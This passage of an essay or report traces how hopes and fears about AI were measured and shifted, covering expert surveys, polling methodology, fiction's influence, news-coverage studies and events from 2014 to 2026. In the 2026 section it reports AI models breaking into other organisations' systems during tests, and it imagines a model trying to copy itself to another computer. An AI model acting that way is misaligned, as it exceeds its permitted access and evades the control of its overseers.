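The newest figures for the people who worry most come from an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median of 25%, and an average of 34%, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The Oxford conference of 2008 produced a median of 19% for extinction from all causes, but the two medians are not directly comparable because disempowerment covers much more than extinction.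 One of the 59 put extinction itself below 10%. The organisers of the 2026 meeting had invited people who already took such dangers seriously. They did not ask for the probability of a wonderful future, but respondents did, on balance, want more resources for work on making the future better.

### What members' surveys and post counts measure

Rationalists and effective altruists have also polled their own members, but mostly about matters only loosely connected with hope and fear. The effective altruists' surveys have focused on which causes deserve resources. Members might rank AI first because they think that extinction is likely, that well-designed AI would cure most diseases, or that too few people work on AI. If AI rises in the ranking, any of these beliefs may have become more common.

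The surveys on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, come closer. In the early 2010s, respondents estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing most people, and the chance that someone alive at the time would live to be a thousand. The first question measures fear of several dangers, not only AI, and the second is a good test of the old transhumanist hope. Tracking both would show whether fear and hope moved in opposite directions on the forum as a whole, but it would show whether individual members had changed their minds only if their answers could be matched from year to year.

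A count of forum posts measures how much attention members pay to a topic, but not how they feel about it. If AI's share of posts rises from 10% to 40%, members are evidently more interested in AI, but they may be excited, alarmed or looking for a job. The share must also have risen on forums for teachers and programmers after ChatGPT was released. Titles are not much better as a guide to mood, as the cheerful programme of the 2010 Singularity Summit shows.

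### How a poll can change when nobody changes their mind

Even a well-worded question about both hope and fear can give misleading results if different people answer it each time. Suppose a forum has 100 members, 20 of them worried and 80 hopeful. If 40 hopeful members leave, the worried share rises from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60). The share would also rise to 33% if nobody left and 13 hopeful members became worried. Polls would show the same change in both cases, although members changed their minds only in the second.

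Selection, meaning a change in who belongs, and conversion, meaning a change in what members believe, can also happen together. Suppose that after the 40 have left, five of the remaining hopeful members become worried. The worried share rises again, to 25 out of 60, or 42%. Of the total 22-point rise, roughly 13 points come from departures and 8 from changes of mind. Anyone with a list of names could calculate this split, but the starting and final percentages alone are not enough.

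The problem affects nearly every survey described here. The early polls questioned whoever attended a conference. The AI Impacts surveys used better samples, but the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so about half had not yet entered it when the 2016 survey took place. Researchers as a group could have become less hopeful because newcomers were less hopeful than the people already there.

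Zhang and colleagues tried to track how individuals' views changed. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 to their earlier answers. The panel's estimate of when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The researchers combined the panel's answers about good and bad outcomes with those of the new respondents, so readers can't tell from the published averages whether the same people had become more afraid. AI Impacts contacted earlier participants again in 2022 for the same purpose, but its published summary doesn't report their results separately.

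Forty-nine people are too few to answer this question. If individuals' answers typically move up or down by 20 points between surveys, the average change across 49 people has a standard error of 20 ÷ √49, or about 3 points. A real shift of less than about 6 points could easily go undetected, and fear rose by only 5 points between 2016 and 2022. With 400 people, the standard error would be 1 point, and a shift of 2 or 3 points would be detectable.

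### A panel and an archive that could separate the cases

A useful panel would start with a list of members from a fixed date and keep surveying them after they left. Researchers could then detect conversion by comparing each person's answers over time, and selection by comparing those who stayed with those who left or joined. In the invented forum, surveying only current members would show the worried share rising from 20% to 33%, while surveying all 100 original members would show no change.

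In each round, researchers would have to ask for the chances of very good, middling and very bad outcomes, always in the same words. They should also ask when people expect superintelligence, since that belief can raise hope and fear together. They would then need to publish how individuals combined their answers, not only the averages.

The mailing lists are better evidence of the mood in the 1990s than asking old Extropians today how they felt in 1996. The messages have dates and authors, whereas recollections like Sotala's are unreliable. A panel survey started now cannot measure how people felt then.

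Researchers could draw a random sample of messages about advanced AI from each year and remove the dates and names. Two people would then independently rate how much hope each message expresses and, on a separate scale, how much fear. If they often disagreed, the scales would need clearer rules. The researchers would then restore the names and compare authors who wrote throughout, authors who stopped and authors who arrived later. For each year, they would also have to average each author's scores before averaging across authors. Otherwise one fearful author who wrote 500 messages would count for more than 100 hopeful authors who wrote four each.

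A study like this would still miss subscribers who read but never posted, and the Extropians' rule of optimism would still distort the results for the early years. Comparing the posts with private letters that the same people wrote in the same weeks could show how large that distortion was.

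## What news coverage and fiction do to beliefs about AI

Most people who answer surveys about AI have seen films and read news stories about it. Those films and stories may affect which futures they consider, before they estimate how likely each one is.

### Good stories and likely futures

Bostrom suggested in *Existential Risks* (2002) that fiction may distort beliefs about the future. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from television, films and novels, he argued, they would overestimate the chances of any future that makes a good plot, because it would feel familiar. He called this the "good-story bias". Films often show human heroes beating an army of robots. They hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and without a successor, though Bostrom thought sudden extinction might be much more probable.

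He suggested correcting for the bias by raising the probability of dull futures and lowering that of dramatic ones. This does not necessarily make people less worried. Someone who gives a 6% chance to a robot war that kills everyone and 1% to a quiet extinction might change these to 3% and 5%, which raises the total chance of extinction from 7% to 8%.

Bostrom proposed the bias as a hypothesis and had not measured it. He called research on how people perceive risk "messy", and warned that even a bias proven for personal dangers might not apply to extinction. The bias could also make people too hopeful. A Singularity that makes everyone immortal is a better story than a century of slightly better medicines, so the optimism of the 1990s may have come partly from science fiction too.

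Yudkowsky (2007) built on Bostrom's point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He did not think they took the films for prophecies, since nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. But the films came easily to mind, and people argued as if the war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet much like Earth and might happen again here.

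Yudkowsky's main objection was that a story has to be specific. A novelist cannot say that the hero has a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. He described the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so this one starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. It takes 98 bits to raise the odds to 1 to 4, and only a handful more to make the claim nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a possibility worth considering, and people who start from a film skip that step.

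Yudkowsky also complained about framing, or presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out over others. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which left out futures that no film had shown. *The Matrix* makes people imagine a long war and ask who would win, whereas he expected a superintelligence to win before any war began. Fiction influenced him too, and he once defended a character in one of Vinge's novels as "crippled" by the loss of his hardware before realising that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who did not exist.

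The same criticism applies to people who warn about AI. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make the dangers of AGI easy to discuss, but that this does not make AGI the greatest risk. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are memorable because they also make a good story. He meant them to illustrate a general argument about goals, and a reader who remembers only the smiley faces has missed that argument.

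### How worry can feed on coverage

A vivid story can also spread because other people are talking about it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When many people rely on it at once, they can set off an "availability cascade", in which talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible and so leads to more talk.

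A wave of news coverage could start when an AI company reports that a model tried to copy itself to another computer during a test. A newspaper puts this on its front page, and readers who had never thought about the possibility begin to worry. They click on similar stories, so editors ask for more, and reporters write up small incidents they would have ignored a month earlier. Then a senator holds a hearing, which produces another week of news. If every ten stories lead to nine more, a wave that starts with ten stories ends after about a hundred. If they lead to eleven, the coverage grows until readers tire of it or another subject takes over.

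Kuran and Sunstein thought two processes drive such a loop. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject take other people's alarm as evidence, which is often reasonable. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear. An engineer who believes the copying incident meant little might keep quiet to avoid looking careless, and her silence would make the experts seem unanimous.

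Campaigners can start a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of suicide hotlines, which supply reporters with stories about suicide at Christmas, when people are most willing to donate, although the suicide rate is not unusually high then. The people who run the hotlines want to save lives, and the donations may save more people than the publicity harms. Kuran and Sunstein insisted that cascades can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, so fear of AI could be justified even if it spread this way.

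They also argued that the same facts can lead to very different outcomes, depending on the first reports. If those reports describe a danger as minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish and few people hear about the danger. Yudkowsky's warnings may have suffered from this in the 2000s. Excitement about AI could spread in the same way, with investors taking one another's enthusiasm as evidence.

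A cascade is easiest to recognise when worry grows while the facts stay the same, as with the Christmas suicides. It is much harder to recognise with AI, because the systems became far more capable while coverage of them grew.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record of newspaper coverage of AI. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers then judged whether each paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and which hopes and fears it expressed.

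Optimistic articles about AI in this newspaper outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined, while the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also increased, but so did hopes for healthcare and education.

Readers' exposure to the fear of losing control of AI grew faster than the share of AI articles that mentioned it, because the news also covered AI much more. If a newspaper goes from 100 AI articles a year to 400, and the share that mention loss of control rises from 2% to 6%, the number that mention it rises from two to 24.

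The evidence for the trend is fairly thin. The fear of losing control came up only 231 times in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two readers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. However, errors that stayed constant over time would not make the fear appear to triple, and a program trained on the newspaper labels found a similar increase in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

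Newspapers probably did not start either the hope or the fear among futurists. Coverage of AI in the *Times* was lowest in 1995, when the Extropians were most hopeful. It did not surge until late 2009, several years after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked out their main arguments.

Films do not explain the timing well either. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and the *Times* linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before worry about losing control rose sharply. Films probably gave people a picture of the danger, which came to mind once something else had put AI in the news. Even researchers find the picture hard to avoid. Fast and Horvitz explained "loss of control" by referring to *Ex Machina* and to Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

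### Coverage since ChatGPT

Recent studies use language models to sort more articles than people could read. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 that reported one or more kinds of harm, actual or feared.

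| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, damage to self-image | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, losing control of AI | 7.2% |
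| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

Stories about existential risk therefore made up less than 3% of the coverage, or about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles. When the researchers checked a sample of 1,060 harms, they found that the model had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate could change the order of two close categories, but they could hardly close the gap between 7% and 51%. The article collection also leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so the news that subscribers read may have a different balance.

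Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). The same three researchers looked more closely at the United States in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In coverage of the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to write about machines that might wipe out humanity, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. Right-wing outlets also reported discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% against 24.9%). Their examples included chatbots biased against conservatives, whereas left-wing outlets wrote about algorithms that refused mortgages to people of colour. Two Americans who tell a pollster they worry about biased AI may therefore mean opposite kinds of bias.

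Coverage also differs between regions. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked two language models to state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American articles focused more on risk, greed and exploitation, and less on progress and cooperation, than those from the other regions.

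Piper and Pearman found that North American journalists write negatively about most things, not just AI. They compared these articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but were not really about AI. In North America, an article had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and 40.8% if it was not. In the other regions, the chance was below 15% for AI articles. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was.

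That adjustment may remove too much. An article warning that AI will destroy jobs is negative because of its claims about AI, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the concern that Piper and Pearman wanted to measure. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing. North American readers get a fairly dark picture of AI, but a less dark one than they get of other subjects.

All three studies end in autumn 2024. They include the first two years of ChatGPT but none of the coverage from 2025 and 2026, when AI systems were much more capable.

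### What a negative word is worth

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer bad news, and click data show how strong it is. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website known for its enticing headlines. Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the headlines led to the same story, any difference in clicks came from the wording.

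The main analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%. No reader would notice the difference, but an editor whose headlines get ten million views would gain about 3,200 clicks by adding one negative word to each.

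These stories were not about AI, and their most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than talk of human extinction. Upworthy's headlines also became somewhat less effective at attracting readers as the site aged. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points to a second incentive. If readers prefer to share bad news, journalists have more reason to write it.

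Neither incentive has made AI coverage mostly negative. Even in North America, two-thirds of the articles in Piper and Pearman's study were neutral or positive. Breakthroughs and product launches can attract readers too. The preference for negative words may affect how editors write headlines more than which stories they choose.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how stories about extinction affect readers. Critics say such stories draw attention away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. If the stories distract individual readers, people who have just read one should worry less about present harms.

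Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, while the fourth read nothing. Each of the first three groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would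 be.

The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risks differed from those of people who had read nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A dash means the experiment did not include the question.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
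| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

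Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it made them slightly more concerned. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

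The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. A real effect should have reappeared in the third, larger experiment, but the rating rose slightly there. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible, but a fall of 0.4 is unlikely.

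*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the result but objected to Hoes calling the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The post's title overstates the findings. If worries about AI were complements, stories about extinction would reliably increase concern about present harms, but they did so clearly in only one experiment. The two kinds of worry seem mostly independent.

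The experiments also used only five short texts, which cannot imitate years of news, and participants answered straight after reading them. The effect could fade within a day or build up with repetition.

Frightening people may also do little to make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for campaigning and policy groups that want the public to act, so they were looking for effective messages. Their conclusion fits poorly with the good-story bias, because the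 more dramatic future was the less effective message.

### The dispute over distraction

Many critics worry less about readers than about newspapers, governments and funders. In 2023 an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why we should not care about both present and future risks. In principle we can, but the two compete for limited space on a newspaper's front page.

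Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, make the critics' case at length. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, politics and infrastructure that any dangerous AI would depend on. They also argue that existential risk attracts the media and politicians because it has a dramatic plot that could end in tragedy. Because attention is limited, focusing on one possible future leaves less attention for other things.

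Bareis and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that politicians have taken up this story. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament. A California bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests for advanced models and made their developers liable for harm. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think such bills steer American policy towards speculative threats.

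These examples show that talk of extinction reached politicians, but they don't show that present harms got less attention as a result. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, and Bareis and colleagues do not identify a law against discrimination or surveillance that failed because of the bill. They also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to believe, because Andreessen's manifesto named "existential risk" as part of a campaign against technology. Their review examined the assumptions in academic papers and did not measure what editors or legislators pay attention to, so they have no data to support their argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

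*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes, step by step, the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in money, people would not necessarily have neglected present harms. Companies have their own reasons to worry about these harms because they damage the brand.

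*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. One reason the experiments cannot settle this is that a participant can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee with ten days for hearings cannot spend nine days on each. Its members could all become more worried about discrimination and still spend less time on it.

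However, the total attention given to AI can also grow. Suppose a committee used to spend two days a year on AI, both on present harms. After a wave of alarm about extinction, it spends ten days on AI, four on extinction and six on present harms. Without the alarm, present harms might still have had only two days, though a critic could say that they deserved all ten.

Editors and legislators also respond to things that the experiments left out. An editor watches what rival papers print and which headlines get clicks. A legislator hears from lobbyists, donors and famous scientists, and may care more about one speech by a Nobel laureate than about many articles. Existential risk could therefore greatly influence policy even though few news stories mention it. If a reputational cascade is under way, a confidential online survey is a poor way to detect it, because people who feel pressure to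 sound alarmed in public can answer honestly in private.

A better test would follow the institutions. Researchers could count the hearings, bills, grants and enforcement staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after a burst of stories about extinction, such as the one in the spring of 2023, and compare places where the burst was large with places where it was small. The critics would have good evidence of distraction if work on discrimination and surveillance grew more slowly where the stories were most common, but they would have to explain why if it grew at least as fast there.

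## When the mood changed: which AI futures were taken seriously from 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and 2026, the idea that AI could end humanity went from a specialists' worry to a subject for summits, fell out of favour in Washington, and then came back. The argument for it hardly changed in that time, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked out most of it by 2004. Editors, donors and ministers were responding to other things, which differed with each shift.

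| Episode | Trigger | Future that gained standing | View that lost it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Warnings from famous scientists and businessmen, and Bostrom's book | Superintelligence escaping human control, probably decades away | Such fears belong to science fiction | Donors and researchers |
| 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Extinction caused by successors to products already on sale | AGI is a problem for later generations | Governments |
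| 2025 | A new US administration, then the cool reception of GPT-5 | AI as a source of growth and national power | AGI is imminent and may kill everyone | The White House |
| 2026 | Job fears, data centres, break-ins by AI agents and a resignation | Loss of control within years, and mass unemployment | AI is ordinary software that will spread slowly | AI company staff, local opponents and some members of Congress |

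### Famous names in 2014 and 2015

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking published a warning about AI in a newspaper article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article took the film *Transcendence* as its starting point. *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July, and in August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book gave journalists a serious text to cite for a worry that some eminent people already had, but it can't have set off the whole episode.

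In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter was hopeful and suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Musk gave the institute $10 million for this research. In December, in one of the biggest responses to the warnings about AI, he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others to build the technology.

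It is hard to say whether any of this frightened the public, because most polls on AI cover a single moment, and Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run figures are rare.

### Governments take it up in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That same March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, says that more than 30,000 experts signed the letter, though anyone could sign it.

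The one-sentence statement of May 2023 went further, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged in a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models.

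In 2014 most warnings about advanced AI came from people who did not sell it, and concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2023 AI companies were themselves warning about the next versions of a product that millions of people had tried, which made the warnings hard for ministers to dismiss as science fiction. But interest faded quickly. According to the Centre's page in March 2026, "we moved on", and people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

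### "Doomer" as an insult in 2025

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. The next month France hosted a successor to Britain's "safety" summit at Bletchley and called it an "action" summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

GPT-5 appeared in August, six months after the summit. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, calls the model "something of a letdown" after enormous publicity. OpenAI had launched it with technical bugs and briefly cut off access to its older models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". The administration had already played down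 the danger before GPT-5 came out, so the disappointment gave it a better argument but does not seem to have caused its position.

The label "doomer" also made the whole case seem to rest on a prediction that AGI was nearly here, so one underwhelming product could seem to refute it. Many of the 20 people interviewed for the article would have called themselves AI safety advocates. Russell said their case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that most people in the field used to think AGI was many decades away and now expected it in anywhere from a few years to twenty. Most of the interviewees had pushed back their own AGI forecasts slightly, and some were relieved to have more time.

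The writer Rohit Krishnan, whose eight conditions for an AI disaster Max More had borrowed, gave a more careful sceptical account in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. He thought GPT-5 was amazing, but he saw worried people calming down because others were disappointed in it and because a year of new models had done no visible harm. He wrote that companies were adopting AI slowly and that it was "even beginning to feel like regular IT". This was reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, but it didn't hold for long. His list of things that had not happened included an AI system hacking the Pentagon. Less than a year later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, though not the Pentagon's.

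The American public did not clearly share Washington's mood. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the share who were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% to 43%. The second rise is small for a poll of about 1,100 people, but the poll shows no fall in concern.

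### Jobs, data centres and break-ins in 2026

Opposition to AI grew in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) compiles dozens of surveys. In one series, by Change Research, support for building data centres locally fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 26% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%. Opponents mostly talked about water, electricity and local quality of life. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. It also reports that Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars toward helping AI-friendly candidates in the midterm elections.

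The older fear returned in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic admitted that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident led several thousand AI laboratory employees to sign a letter calling for a "managed slowdown".

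On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. According to Computertrends' summary of his posts, he thought many people at OpenAI did not grasp the scale of the risk, while people at Anthropic did but would not slow down for fear that a less careful competitor would get there first. He wanted the laboratories to coordinate and was willing to consider a temporary ban on making models more capable.

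Two of his former colleagues backed him under their own names. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considered the risk from current models low, but said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior people in the field tended to worry more.

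Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the timing of his departure is some evidence for that. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Some people on X suspected that the warning was part of a publicity campaign for stricter regulation, but nobody has produced independent evidence that a political group or donor organised it.

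The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when many similar ones had not. Coxon wasn't the first to leave Anthropic with a warning that year. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, had resigned in February with a letter about a world in peril. But by September readers could connect such a warning with the July break-ins, and many were already angry about jobs and electricity bills. It also helped that Coxon had given up money and that senior colleagues agreed with him in public. A single case can't show which of these mattered most.

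Within a week, Dario Amodei had called for companies to slow down and Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to *Politico*, an account of that week in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *Politico* also reports that Amodei feared a swarm of runaway models might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This disaster would fall well short of extinction, and it was much easier to imagine after July.

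Before the resignation, on 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce the best-known bill, a permanent ban on superintelligence. It would also halt work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety standards, according to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026). President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He met technology executives at the White House that month and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

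### How the question changes the mood

Pollsters have measured American opinion of AI dozens of times since 2021, and their figures look inconsistent until one compares the questions.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. More concerned was the answer of 52%, compared with 37% in 2021. The 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but the new wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because concern was only 38% when Pew used it in December 2022. Concern reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

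Over those eight months, the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. Most of the newly worried people therefore seem to have had mixed feelings before. From 2021 to 2026, the mainly excited share fell from 18% to 9%.

The steady total since 2023 also combines two opposite trends. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

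The research company Gallup and Bentley University found a different pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), released in July, reports that the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The earlier improvement did not appear in Pew's results. Gallup asks about harm while Pew asks about feelings, and someone can grow more used to a technology without becoming excited about it.

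Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a mid-October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults.

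| Poll in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concerned, excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, released in July | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Negative or positive effect on society, or not sure | 39% | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in your daily life | 53% | 34% |
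| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for you personally | 49% | 50% |

The share of Americans who view AI favourably ranges from 9% to 50%, depending on the question. Polls that offer a middle answer find few enthusiasts, because people who see some good in AI choose the middle. Many of these people lean towards hope when they have to pick a side. Pessimists still outnumber optimists on every question except the last.

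People are apparently much less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on everyone else. Users are also more positive. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a good effect on society, and 27% expected a bad one. But Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that while 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, only 16% expect AI to be good for society over the next 20 years.

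### Whether the public shares the futurists' fear

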